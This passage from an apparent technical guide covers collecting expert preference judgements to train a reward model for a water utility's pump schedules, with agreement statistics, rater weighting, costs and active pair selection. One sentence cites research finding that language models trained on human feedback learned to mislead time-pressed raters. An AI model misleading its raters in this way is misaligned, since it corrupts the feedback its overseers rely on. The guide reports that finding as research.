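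GPT-4 identified which of three features each reason mentioned (distance to people, distance to the goal and speed), whether the rater approved, and whether the feature's value was high or low. If a rater liked the robot keeping its distance from people, a program found the part of the chosen video where the robot was farthest from them, and training raised the predicted reward there. If the rater complained, training lowered the predicted reward at the part that matched the complaint.

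With 400 choices in each group, the robot trained with raters' reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. Raters gave a reason for 61% of the choices in which they had a preference. GPT-4 identified the features correctly about 86% of the time, but about 12% of the time it named a feature the rater had not mentioned. Holk and colleagues compared the groups by number of choices, not minutes, so the gain per minute of a rater's time is unknown.

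Later results are less encouraging about asking for reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared trained behaviours without knowing which method had produced them. Adding reasons to the choices raised a method's preference rate from 33% to 65% at one setting and from 23% to 67% at another. Adding a regularisation term instead, which restrains the fitted model, raised the rates to 68% and 82%, and using both gave 67% and 80%. Zilberstein and colleagues also invited written explanations, which 13 people supplied. Language models that read the explanations and earlier answers predicted at most 79.2% of these people's further choices, while the simple weighted sum predicted 82.3%.

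None of this shows how useful an engineer's reasons would be, since Holk and colleagues used crowd workers and Zilberstein and colleagues recruited from academic communities. An engineer can name a cause, such as a sticking valve, that a crowd worker would not know about. The utility doesn't need a language model to extract the reasons from only 720 comparisons, because one person can read that many short sentences in a day or two and look for missing checks.

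*From Weights to Words* (2026) includes a quicker format, in which a program proposes three inferences about what the participant values and the participant keeps or removes each one. This saves writing, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible reason that played no part in their choice.

### Screen position and polished presentation

Some raters lean towards the option on one side of the screen. *OSCAR* (2026) models this for AI graders by adding a term to the usual choice formula:

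P(choose left) = σ(γx + b).

Here x is how much better the left-hand schedule is, γ is how strongly the rater responds to quality, and b is the rater's bias towards the left-hand side. When the two schedules are equally good, x is zero, so any departure from 50% comes from b.

Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers removes a rater's bias toward one side, but it also makes the rater seem less sensitive to differences between schedules. For nearly equal schedules, the apparent sensitivity falls from γ to γ(1 − D²), where D is the gap between the chances of choosing left and right when the schedules are equal. If a rater picks the left one of two equal schedules 60% of the time, D is 0.2 and the apparent sensitivity falls by 4%. At 80%, D is 0.6 and it falls by 36%. These percentages are illustrative, not measured from engineers, but the same formula applies to any rater.

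Showing every pair twice would also halve the number of different pairs the engineers can judge. Randomising which schedule appears on the left and estimating b, the preference for the left, along with the scores takes fewer judgements. The randomisation is necessary because if the newer schedule were always on the left, nobody could separate a preference for the left from a preference for the newer schedule. *DIAL* (2026), another study of AI graders, cites statistical work from 1977 that included order effects in paired-comparison models.

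The effect of polish is harder to remove by randomising. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that raters working under a time limit made more errors after a model had been trained on human feedback. More recent evidence suggests that experts still respond to presentation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed judgements from more than 736 clinicians, who chose between pairs of AI answers to medical questions and scored each answer on several criteria. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588 against 0.551. This shows that an expert's choice is not purely a judgement of safety, but it doesn't prove that polish misled the clinicians, because a complete answer may really be a better one.

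The clinicians also marked 38.7% of the answers to longer cases as inaccurate, compared with 23.7% for shorter ones. If complicated situations also produce more faults in schedules, the engineers should have more time for the stressed cases than for ordinary ones.

The utility can remove much of the polish from how the schedules are presented. One program should draw both schedules in the same layout and on the same axes, since a difference of 0.3 metres looks large on a scale from 3 to 4 metres and small on one from 0 to 10. If the language model also writes a justification for its schedule, the form should hide it until the engineer has chosen.

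### One overall question or one for each criterion

Suppose schedules P and Q both pass every check. P costs $60 less a day, needs fewer pump starts and has no switches near a shift change. If a pump fails at six in the evening, P's reserve lasts two hours and Q's lasts five. An engineer asked to compare the schedules on cost, wear, hand-over and recovery after a fault prefers P on the first three and Q on the last, so P wins three to one if the answers are counted. But the same engineer picks Q when asked which schedule the utility should run, because the night crew needs about three hours to find the fault and start another pump.

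Giving recovery a weight of four would correct this result but produce wrong ones in other cases. If the reserves lasted five and eight hours, both would be long enough and P should win on the other criteria, yet the weighted count would still choose Q. An expert answering the overall question takes such thresholds into account without anyone having to specify them, but the answer doesn't show what decided the choice.

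Elhassan and colleagues collected both overall choices and harmlessness scores from clinicians, so their data show how often the two disagree. In 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness than the rejected one only 4.0% of the time. It scored the same or lower 46.0% of the time, so most of those cases were ties. These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Clinicians rarely chose an answer that they considered less safe, but many of their choices carried no information about safety. A reward model trained only on overall choices would lack that information too.

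The utility should therefore train on the overall choice and use the answers to the separate questions to find out what the engineer based it on. The overall question should come first, so that the engineer doesn't just add up the criteria. When a clinician's overall choice conflicted with the separate scores, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the choice if the rejected response had scored higher on harmlessness or accuracy. The utility has only six engineers, so it can ask the engineer which judgement was a mistake.

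The wording also needs care, because "Which is better?" leaves each engineer to decide for whom. Holk and colleagues told their raters to imagine being the people around the robot and to judge by their own comfort and by how well the robot reached its goal. An engineer may favour an easy night if they imagine being on shift, or a cheap one if they imagine paying the bill. "Which schedule should the utility run tomorrow?" is closer to the decision the system will make. In a calibration session, the engineers can agree on what words such as "wear" include.

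Some designers would also tell the rater what a comparison is meant to find out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a user study in which some participants first read an explanation naming the feature that the robot's reward left unclear. The researchers expected this to make the questions easier and the learned reward more accurate. But an engineer who is asked for an overall judgement and told that the question concerns pump wear may give wear too much weight.

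Raters also need a way to say that two schedules are about equal. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with an eight-point scale that forces a preference. Holk and colleagues' raters chose neither video 13.75% of the time, and Zilberstein and colleagues' respondents answered "too close to call" on 12 of 260 test pairs. Forcing an answer in such cases would mostly add noise, while a tie is useful because it indicates that the two scores should be close.

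Finally, the form should ask whether the engineer would accept each schedule in service. Choices alone can't show this.

### A completed comparison form

The engineer, schedules and figures on this form are invented. The stressed situation is a pump failure at 18:00 with demand 20% above the forecast. The screen gives the frequency of evening pump failures as about twice a year.

| Result | P | Q | Difference (Q − P) |
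|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: energy cost | $780 | $840 | +$60 |
| Ordinary day: lowest tank level | 3.4 m | 3.9 m | +0.5 m |
| Ordinary day: pump starts | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Ordinary day: switches within half an hour of a shift change | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Pump failure: time until the tank falls to 3 m | 2 hours | 5 hours | +3 hours |

For the overall question and the four criteria, the engineer chooses from "P clearly", "P slightly", "too close to call", "Q slightly" and "Q clearly".

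| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which schedule should the utility run tomorrow? | Q clearly |
| What was the main reason? | "P leaves two hours after a pump failure. The night crew needs about three." |
| Which is better on cost? | P slightly |
| Which is better on pump wear? | P slightly |
| Which is better for hand-over between shifts? | P clearly |
| Which is better for recovery after a fault? | Q clearly |
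| Would you accept P in service? | No |
| Would you accept Q in service? | Yes |
| Did you need anything that the screen didn't show? | "Whether the standby pump is back from repair." |
| Recorded by the program | Q on the left, chosen at random; 18 minutes |

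## Measuring agreement among a few experts and combining their judgements

The engineer who completed that form chose Q. A colleague looking at the same screen might choose P because it needs fewer pump starts. The utility needs to know how often its engineers would disagree, since conflicting choices train the reward model towards opposite preferences. It also needs a rule for combining those choices.

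### Raw agreement, kappa and self-consistency

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two engineers who tossed coins would still agree half the time, so statisticians correct for the agreement expected by chance. For two raters the usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

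When engineers choose between two schedules, the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is close to 50% because the program randomly chooses which schedule goes on the left. It can be much higher for other questions on the form. If two engineers each accept 90% of schedules for service, they will agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so a raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters. It measures agreement on each item as the share of rater pairs that agree. If four of the six engineers pick Q and two pick P, 7 of the 15 pairs agree, so the item contributes 0.47. The average over all items replaces pₒ in the formula. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. It is one minus the ratio of the average penalty for the raters' actual disagreements to the average penalty if their scores were paired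 at random. The penalty is often the square of the gap between the two scores.

Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer to the same item twice. The repeat should come a few weeks later, with the sides swapped, so that the engineer is unlikely to remember the item. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data contain both conflicts between raters and inconsistency within one rater. Comparing self-consistency with agreement between raters helps to explain a disagreement. Suppose two engineers each repeat their own choices 85% of the time. If they shared the same standards and differed only through random slips, they would also agree with each other about 85% of the time. If they agree only 70% of the time, slips can't explain the gap, and the engineers probably apply different standards or know different things.

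### How little a small panel can learn about itself

Suppose two engineers judge the same 20 pairs of schedules and agree on 16. With 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. Its standard error is roughly

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) / 0.50 = 0.18,

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.95. An exact binomial calculation is safer with so few items, and it gives 0.13 to 0.89. Either way, the engineers could be agreeing only slightly more often than chance or almost all the time.

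To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side, both engineers would have to judge about 246 pairs, but each has time for only 120. The utility can instead estimate average agreement across the panel. If it gives 100 of its pairs to two engineers each, in rotating combinations, it uses 100 of its 720 comparisons on second judgements and learns the panel's average kappa to within about 0.16. Any particular two engineers then share only six or seven pairs, so the utility still knows almost nothing about which engineers disagree.

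Measuring self-consistency is just as demanding. Repeating 20 comparisons per engineer takes 120 comparisons, a sixth of the total, and still leaves each engineer's self-consistency estimate as uncertain as the kappa above. A panel of six can roughly estimate its overall noise, but it can't rank its members by reliability unless they differ greatly.

### What four studies of real experts found

In four studies of specialist work, real experts judged the same items, though none of the items was an operational policy.

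For *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a design file. They asked experts in each occupation to compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. A comparison took over an hour on average, four times as long as the utility allows. The researchers scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the AI model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as one minus the gap between their scores, and it averaged 70.8%. They considered kappa less suitable because the scores are ordered, although weighted kappa can handle ordered scores.

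For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.44. The interval is narrow because there were thousands of pairs, more than a utility could afford to have judged.

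The study closest to engineering practice is much smaller. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can build working models in Simulink, software that engineers use to simulate physical systems and their controllers. Two experts independently rated 30 of these models from 1 to 5 for how well they met the task's requirements. They saw the specification, the model and its simulation results, but not the automatic scores. They gave the same score to 21 models, and their scores differed by one point on seven and by two points on two. Weighted kappa was 0.90, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.96.

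In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), engineers judged whether an AI agent's attempt at a software engineering task met each item on a list of specific criteria. A second engineer repeated the judgements on five of the study's 14 tasks. The engineers agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts, with an interval of 78% to 92%. They also preferred the same attempt in 14 of 15 pairs, but with so few pairs an exact 95% interval runs from 68% to nearly 100%.

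The software study's 85% is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. Three AI graders had judged the same criteria, and wherever they were unanimous, both engineers saw their verdict before confirming or overturning it. Two people who see the same suggestion will agree more often than two who work alone. Also, the interval is about 7 percentage points on either side, whereas 293 independent verdicts would give about 4. It is probably wider because verdicts on the same task are correlated. Likewise, six answers about one pair of schedules on the utility's form are not six independent observations.

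| Study | Judges and items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Quality of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts in 44 occupations, pairs of work products | 70.8%, with partial credit for ties | Not reported | Varied with the AI model |
| Lv and colleagues | 16 experts, 5,651 pairs of reports | 71.4% | 0.43 | The two best reports for each query |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 experts, 30 Simulink models | Same score for 70% | 0.90 (weighted) | From failed to fully working |
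| Heiner and colleagues | 2 engineers for each of 5 tasks, 293 verdicts | 85% | Not reported | One specific criterion at a time |

### Why the figures differ so much

Experts agree more when they can check the answer. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The software engineers judged narrow criteria, some of which they could check in the code. The Simulink experts could see simulation results.

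The utility uses a simulator to test whether a schedule respects the limits, which is the easiest kind of question to check. Its engineers judge the remaining questions, such as whether a crew could recover in time. They will therefore probably agree less often than the Simulink experts did, but low agreement would not show that they are poor engineers.

The range of quality among the models also affects kappa. Zhang and colleagues chose models from every level, including seven that had failed a basic check and eight with high automatic scores. The average squared gap between their experts' scores was 0.5. If they used squared penalties, as the figures imply, a kappa of 0.90 means that pairing the scores at random would give an average squared gap of about 5, since 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90.

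Now suppose the same two experts make the same errors on models of similar quality. Each expert gives 40% of the models a 3, 40% a 4, 10% a 2 and 10% a 5. Random pairing would give an average squared gap of only 1.3, and kappa would fall to 1 − 0.5/1.3 = 0.62. The experts are just as careful, but the models have fewer obvious differences for them to agree on.

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) uses experts' ratings of students' counselling in simulated medical and school consultations. Most scores were 3 or 4 out of 5. In two of the three collections, experts who rated the same session gave the same score only 42% to 47% of the time.

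Lv and colleagues deliberately narrowed the range of quality by keeping only the two best reports for each query. They argue that easy pairs teach a model less about fine distinctions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more about weaker AI models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's.

The utility may therefore see agreement fall as training succeeds. Early in training, one schedule in a pair is often clearly worse. Later, both may be good, and the engineers will split more often. Kappa could be lower in the third round even if the engineers are rating as carefully as before. To check for this, the utility should include pairs from a fixed set in every round. If agreement also falls on those pairs, the raters or their instructions have changed.

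### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement matters mainly as a clue to how often the raters are right. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

pₒ = q² + (1 − q)², so q = ½ (1 + √(2pₒ − 1)).

An agreement rate of 71%, about what Lv and colleagues measured, gives q = 0.82, where q is the probability that a single rater is right. A majority of three such raters is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 92%.

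This formula doesn't apply to GDPval's almost identical figure of 70.8%, because that figure includes partial credit for ties. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% agreement with any colleague.

A model can match experts' majority votes more often than the experts agree with one another, although their agreement rate is commonly read as an upper bound. Under the assumptions above, a model that always identified the better report would match the majority votes in Lv and colleagues' test about 92% of the time. Their own model matched 65.7%, which they regard as close to the 71.4% agreement rate they describe as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' choices.

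The rate at which experts agree is too low an upper bound on a reward model's accuracy, even if there is no right answer and experts differ only in taste. If 80% of experts prefer one report, two random experts agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that picks the popular report matches a random expert 80% of the time. The utility therefore shouldn't excuse a reward model that predicts only 70% of choices correctly because the utility's engineers agree with each other only 70% of the time.

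Averaging helps with scores as well as choices. In the school consultations that Hallmen and André used, a single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.53, where 1 means that all the variation in scores reflects real differences between sessions. The average of four experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.82. Most of the ratings in that study still came from one expert each, and most of the utility's choices will too.

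### When raters share the same mistake

The increase from 82% to 92% depends on the engineers making mistakes independently. If all six share a bias, such as the dislike of low tanks mentioned earlier, asking a third engineer won't correct the other two.

The effect can be large. Suppose a shared habit leads every engineer to the same wrong answer on some fraction of the pairs, and they err independently on the rest. The table holds the observed agreement at 71%.

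| Pairs where everyone shares the mistake | Accuracy of one engineer | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 72% | 80% |
| 20% | 61% | 69% |

The utility would see the same agreement in every row. In the last row, even a vote of a hundred engineers who shared the habit could be right at most 80% of the time.

Presentation can have a similar effect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed labels from the work but warn that graders may still have recognised some AI models by their style. Two graders who both dislike that style will agree for a reason unrelated to quality.

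The utility needs evidence from outside the panel to find mistakes that its experts share. An engineer from another utility could judge some of the same pairs and explain any answer that differs from the panel's. Operating records can help too, because the utility may already have run a schedule that its engineers reject. If the engineers say a tank level of 3.2 metres is dangerous, someone can look up what happened on the nights when the tank fell that low. Nights without incident are weak evidence about rare failures, but the records can at least show whether the fear has a basis in the utility's own history.

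### Calibration sessions

Some disagreements arise because engineers understand the question differently. One may count a delayed pump start as "wear", while another may count only extra starts. A calibration session is a meeting in which raters compare answers and agree on what the questions mean. The utility could run one as follows:

1. Each engineer judges the same eight pairs alone, using the full form.
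2. Someone who isn't judging collects the answers and picks out the pairs on which the engineers split.
3. The engineers discuss these pairs for an hour, saying which fact or criterion decided each answer.
4. They write any agreed definitions into the form, and a programmer adds any new automatic checks.
5. Each engineer judges eight new pairs alone.

At 15 minutes a pair, this takes each engineer five hours and the whole panel 30 hours, which is a sixth of the panel's total time. The utility can still use the 96 choices as training data, but they cover only 16 different pairs.

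The choice of pairs matters because the engineers probably agreed long ago on how to run an ordinary evening. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) developed language models for law, tax and journalism, and directed their experts' work towards subjects that the existing training data covered thinly. The utility could similarly calibrate on situations that the engineers have rarely discussed, such as a pump failure during a heatwave.

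Written definitions help preserve the results of a session. In the software study, nearly every criterion came with a note on how to apply it. The Simulink experts had a description for each point on their scale, and a 3 meant either a borderline case or too little evidence to decide. The pump form could separate these two cases, because "too close to call" is a different answer from "I can't tell from this screen".

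Agreement should be measured using the engineers' answers from before the discussion, because agreement after an hour's discussion partly reflects who was most persuasive. A session can also create the shared mistakes in the table above, particularly if a senior engineer speaks first and the others defer. The chair should therefore ask the most junior engineer to explain their choice first and let the group leave a disagreement unresolved.

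### Weighting raters by reliability or specialism

Counting every choice equally seems wasteful if some raters are more reliable than others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value αₖ for each rater k to the Bradley–Terry model and learn it together with the scores:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(αₖ (R(i) − R(j))).

A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and a value of 0 means the rater picks at random. When two schedules' scores differ by 1.8, a rater with a value of −1 picks the better one only 14% of the time, so the model learns from the opposite of that rater's choices. Hosseini and colleagues call their method TriTrust because it can trust, ignore or flip each rater.

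Training adjusts the trust values in the same way as the scores, lowering the value for a rater who often picks the lower-scoring schedule. The raters don't have to judge the same pairs, so the utility would pay for fewer duplicate judgements, but their comparisons must still overlap enough to link their scores.

Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the method's predicted choices unchanged, so the data alone can't determine which raters are reliable or which schedules are better. The accuracy formula has the same problem, because raters who are right 82% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as raters who are wrong 82% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that reliable raters outnumber those who consistently choose the worse option. They start all the scores at zero, so the larger group determines the sign of the scores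 early in training.

In experiments with synthetic raters, the method found the right direction in about 99% of the settings with a reliable majority. On four simulated robot-control tasks with a mix of reliable raters and noisy or adversarial ones, it produced better controllers than three existing methods. These mixtures test whether the method can identify raters who answer randomly or adversarially, which engineers in a control room rarely do.

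Differences between real engineers are likely to be subtler. Even if the utility knew the right answer to all 120 of one engineer's comparisons, it could estimate that engineer's accuracy only to within about 7 percentage points. A learned trust value is even less certain, because the method compares each engineer's choices with scores that come mostly from the other five. If only one engineer knows about the bad bearing in pump 3, that engineer will often disagree with the rest about pump 3, and the method may give less weight to the panel's best-informed choices.

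A low or negative trust value is therefore more useful as a reason to talk to the engineer than as a weight. The engineer may have unusual knowledge or have misunderstood the question, or the program may have a fault, such as swapped labels on the screen. Automatically flipping the engineer's choices would hide any of these causes.

PrefMoE takes a different approach, and its terminology is confusing because its "experts" are parts of the reward model, not people. The model has four components that each score a run of the robot, and a further component decides how much weight each score gets:

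r(x) = Σ gₖ(x) rₖ(x), where the weights gₖ(x) add up to one.

The weights depend on the run x, so the model can apply one standard to a fast run and another to a cautious one. For pump schedules, one component might specialise in ordinary days and another in failures.

But the weights don't depend on who is judging. If a maintenance engineer and an operations engineer disagree about the same pair, the model still gives each schedule a single score, so the scores have to be a compromise between their judgements. Training also pushes the model towards using all four components equally on average, although there may not be four standards, or they may not be equally common.

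Yuan and colleagues used real human choices for their walking-robot and maze tasks, from a pool of 100 crowd workers with no specialist role. Their method had the highest average result in each of three groups of tasks, but not the best result on every task. These results support the idea that a single standard fits some preference data badly, but they don't show that 720 choices by engineers are enough to learn several standards.

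The utility already knows its engineers' specialisms, so it has less need to infer them. It can send pairs that differ mainly in pump starts to the engineers who maintain the pumps, and pairs that differ mainly in hand-over to those who work the shifts. Learning a separate trust value for each of six engineers on each of four criteria would mean estimating 24 values from 720 comparisons, or 30 per value.

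### Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong or unreliable, but all of these calculations treat disagreement as a sign that someone is. Suppose three of the six engineers work in maintenance and prefer P for its fewer pump starts, while the other three work in operations and prefer Q for its longer reserve. Both groups are competent and consistent, but they have different responsibilities.

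A single agreement figure can hide a split between groups of engineers. In an invented example, six engineers form two groups of three. They agree 85% of the time with colleagues from their own group and 65% of the time with the other group. The average over all 15 pairs of engineers is 73%, which looks like moderate noise. The utility should calculate agreement within and between groups separately, though a small panel limits what it can detect. If two engineers judge each of 100 comparisons, with 40 judged by engineers from the same group and 60 by engineers from different groups, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points.

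The reasons on the form are often more informative than the statistics. If an engineer misread the plot, the utility can ask for a corrected answer. If the maintenance engineer knows about a bad bearing and the operations engineer doesn't, the utility should tell both and ask again. If both know the same facts and still disagree, their priorities differ, and more comparisons won't change that.

A majority vote handles this last case badly. With four operations engineers and two from maintenance, operations would win every such dispute, so whoever chose the panel would have unintentionally decided how much pump wear matters. Keeping every individual choice in the training data is better, because a four-to-two split then produces a smaller gap between the scores than a unanimous vote would. But the size of that gap would still depend on who was on the panel.

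The manager responsible for both the pumps and the night crew should therefore set the priority openly. To help, the utility could fit a separate reward model to each group's choices and look for schedules that both models score highly. Each model would be trained on about 360 comparisons, so the scores would be rough, and engineers from both groups should check the schedules before the manager chooses. If no schedule satisfies both groups, the manager has to decide how many extra pump starts a longer reserve is worth.

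## Costing expert time and choosing which comparisons to buy

More comparisons won't settle a dispute over priorities, but the utility still needs several hundred for everything else, and they are expensive. If all six engineers first judge the same 20 pairs, they use 120 of their 720 judgements. The utility can use the other 600 on 600 different pairs.

Judging the shared pairs takes each engineer five hours, as long as the calibration session described earlier, so the utility could turn this work into a calibration session by replacing four pairs with an hour's discussion. For the same number of extra judgements, the shared pairs measure the panel's average agreement about as well as the rotating pairs described earlier, and they give any two engineers more pairs in common.

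At a hypothetical rate of $120 an hour, the panel's 180 hours cost $21,600. Each 15-minute judgement costs $30, or $36 if the cost of the shared set is spread over the 600 pairs. The cost rises if the experts work more slowly. The engineer who completed the example form took 18 minutes. At that pace, the panel would make only 600 judgements, leaving 480 pairs after the shared set, at $45 each.

### Costs that the hourly rate leaves out

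For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation. A utility that priced its comparisons this way would probably underestimate the cost. It pays its engineers whether or not they compare schedules, so the true cost of an hour is whatever it takes to get their ordinary work done. If colleagues cover a third of the 180 hours on overtime at $180 an hour, the total rises to $25,200, or $42 a pair. If nobody covers, the result is a postponed pump inspection or a tired night shift, which won't appear in any budget.

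Spread over six weeks, the comparisons take 30 hours a week, about three-quarters of a full-time engineer's hours. The utility also has to pay a programmer to build the form and somebody to run the calibration session. It does save on recruitment, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience in the occupation and put candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

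Bad timing can also waste money. Lambert warns that buyers of preference data must book specialists weeks ahead, and that data which doesn't fit straight into a training pipeline often goes stale. The utility needs its engineers to compare schedules from its current model, so if it frees them in March and the model isn't ready until April, those hours are lost. It should run the whole process once with made-up answers before the engineers start.

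### What other projects have paid

Most published costs are for judgements that are much quicker to make than judgements of engineering policies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large project to train reward models for chat assistants. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of labelling opinions in German restaurant reviews.

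| Project | Who judged | Time for each judgement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fewer than 20 trained annotators | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 a pair |
| Donhauser and colleagues | Crowdworkers at £9 an hour | Not given | £0.41 a sentence, for three people's labels |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts in 44 occupations | Over an hour on average | Over $120 at the utility's invented rate |
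| The utility (invented) | Six engineers | 15 minutes | $36 a pair |

The utility's price of $36 a pair is about 50 to 360 times the price Liu and colleagues report, and theirs is probably an underestimate because some of their annotators were unpaid co-authors. In their recipe for planning a budget, they suggest buying around 100,000 carefully selected human judgements, which in their example costs $50,000 at 50 cents each. At the utility's price, $50,000 would buy about 1,400 pairs. Its engineers would need 25,000 hours to judge 100,000 pairs.

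On a larger scale, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task for each AI model on 220 GDPval tasks. At $120 an hour, the 1,980 comparisons for each model would cost about $240,000 even if each took only an hour.

Whether experts are worth the extra money depends on the difficulty of the judgement. Donhauser and colleagues trained several language-processing models on labels from an expert, students, crowdworkers and a language model. The expert's labels gave the best result in six of eight tests. When the task was to identify each opinion's topic and whether the opinion was favourable, a fine-tuned model scored 86.4 with the expert's labels and 85.6 with the crowdworkers'. When annotators also had to mark the exact words the opinion referred to, the scores were 71.5 and 65.5.

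In that study, one expert's labels beat a majority vote of three crowdworkers. But the expert, a doctoral student, was revising labels from an earlier project, so the labels were partly other people's work. The results still support paying engineers for the hard judgements and using the simulator for the easy ones.

### One label on 600 pairs or three labels on 200

With 600 judgements left, the utility can collect one on each of 600 pairs or three on each of 200. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine several judgements, and a majority is more often right than one rater. But the utility gives up two new pairs for every pair on which it collects three judgements.

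Information theory offers a way to compare the two plans. One bit is the information in a fully reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If a rater is right with probability q, an answer carries

1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H is the binary entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. A rater who guesses has q = 0.5 and provides no information. The accuracies calculated earlier were 82.4% for one expert and 91.8% for a majority of three, so one expert's answer carries 0.33 bits and the majority's answer carries 0.59.

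| Plan | Bits per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One answer on 600 pairs | 0.33 | 197 |
| Three answers on 200 pairs, majority vote | 0.59 | 118 |
| Three answers on 200 pairs, all votes kept | 0.66 | 133 |

The last row is higher than the one above it because a unanimous vote is more reliable than a split one, and a majority vote treats them the same. Even so, the second and third answers on a pair together add only about as much as one answer on a new pair.

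This count measures what the utility learns about which schedule is better in each pair. A reward model also has to generalise to schedules that nobody has judged, which is another reason to prefer variety. If the engineers share mistakes, the extra answers would be even less informative. When judgements are close to guesswork, the choice between the two plans hardly matters. At 60% accuracy, both yield about 17 bits if the utility keeps all the votes.

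Collecting repeated judgements of the same pair is still right in several cases, including testing. If single engineers are right 82% of the time, even a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong on 18% of their answers, so pairs kept for testing should have several judgements each. Patwardhan and colleagues, who were measuring AI models rather than training them, had three experts grade each piece of work. The utility's 20 shared pairs, with six answers each, can serve as a small test set, provided nobody trains on them.

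A second opinion is also worth buying when an engineer's answer contradicts a confident prediction. It costs $30 and helps show whether the engineer made a mistake or knows something the others don't. It is worth buying one too when the answer to a pair could change how the finished system treats a dangerous situation.

Repeating a comparison is also worthwhile when new pairs are expensive to prepare. Under the assumptions above, getting three answers on one pair becomes as good value as getting single answers once preparing a pair costs about as much as judging it. The utility can prepare pairs with a simulator at almost no cost. If every pair needed a field trial, it would be better to ask several engineers about each one.

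The utility could instead save money by giving engineers less time. Halving the time to seven and a half minutes would double the number of pairs, and by the same count this would pay if accuracy stayed above about 73%. Nobody has measured how quickly engineers' accuracy falls when they hurry. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that careful judgements are worth paying for. When their annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their judgements raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had guidance for each pair and could check facts with search engines and AI tools, the score rose by 3.2 points.

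### Choosing pairs by what they would teach the model

Some pairs are worth more than others. If every earlier answer implies that an engineer will prefer schedule A, paying $36 to hear it again is poor value. Active selection means using the current reward model to decide which pairs to buy next. For the utility it would work like this:

1. The language model proposes schedules, the simulator removes the unsafe ones, and a program lists the possible pairs. Forty schedules for one evening make 780 pairs.
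2. The program fits several reward models to the answers collected so far. They all fit those answers reasonably well, but they differ where the data leave room.
3. Each reward model predicts the chance that an engineer would prefer the first schedule in each pair.
4. The program calculates how much an answer would be expected to narrow down the choice between the reward models.
5. It picks a batch of high-scoring pairs, spread over different situations.
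6. The engineers judge the batch, and the program refits the models and repeats the process.

The usual measure for the fourth step is the expected information gain. With M reward models, where model m predicts probability pₘ and the average prediction is p̄, it is

gain = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the engineer's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which reward model was right, because engineers are not perfectly consistent. The difference is how much we can expect to learn from the answer about which reward model is right.

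| Pair | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | Total uncertainty | Average within models | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| L | 90% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| M | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| N | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

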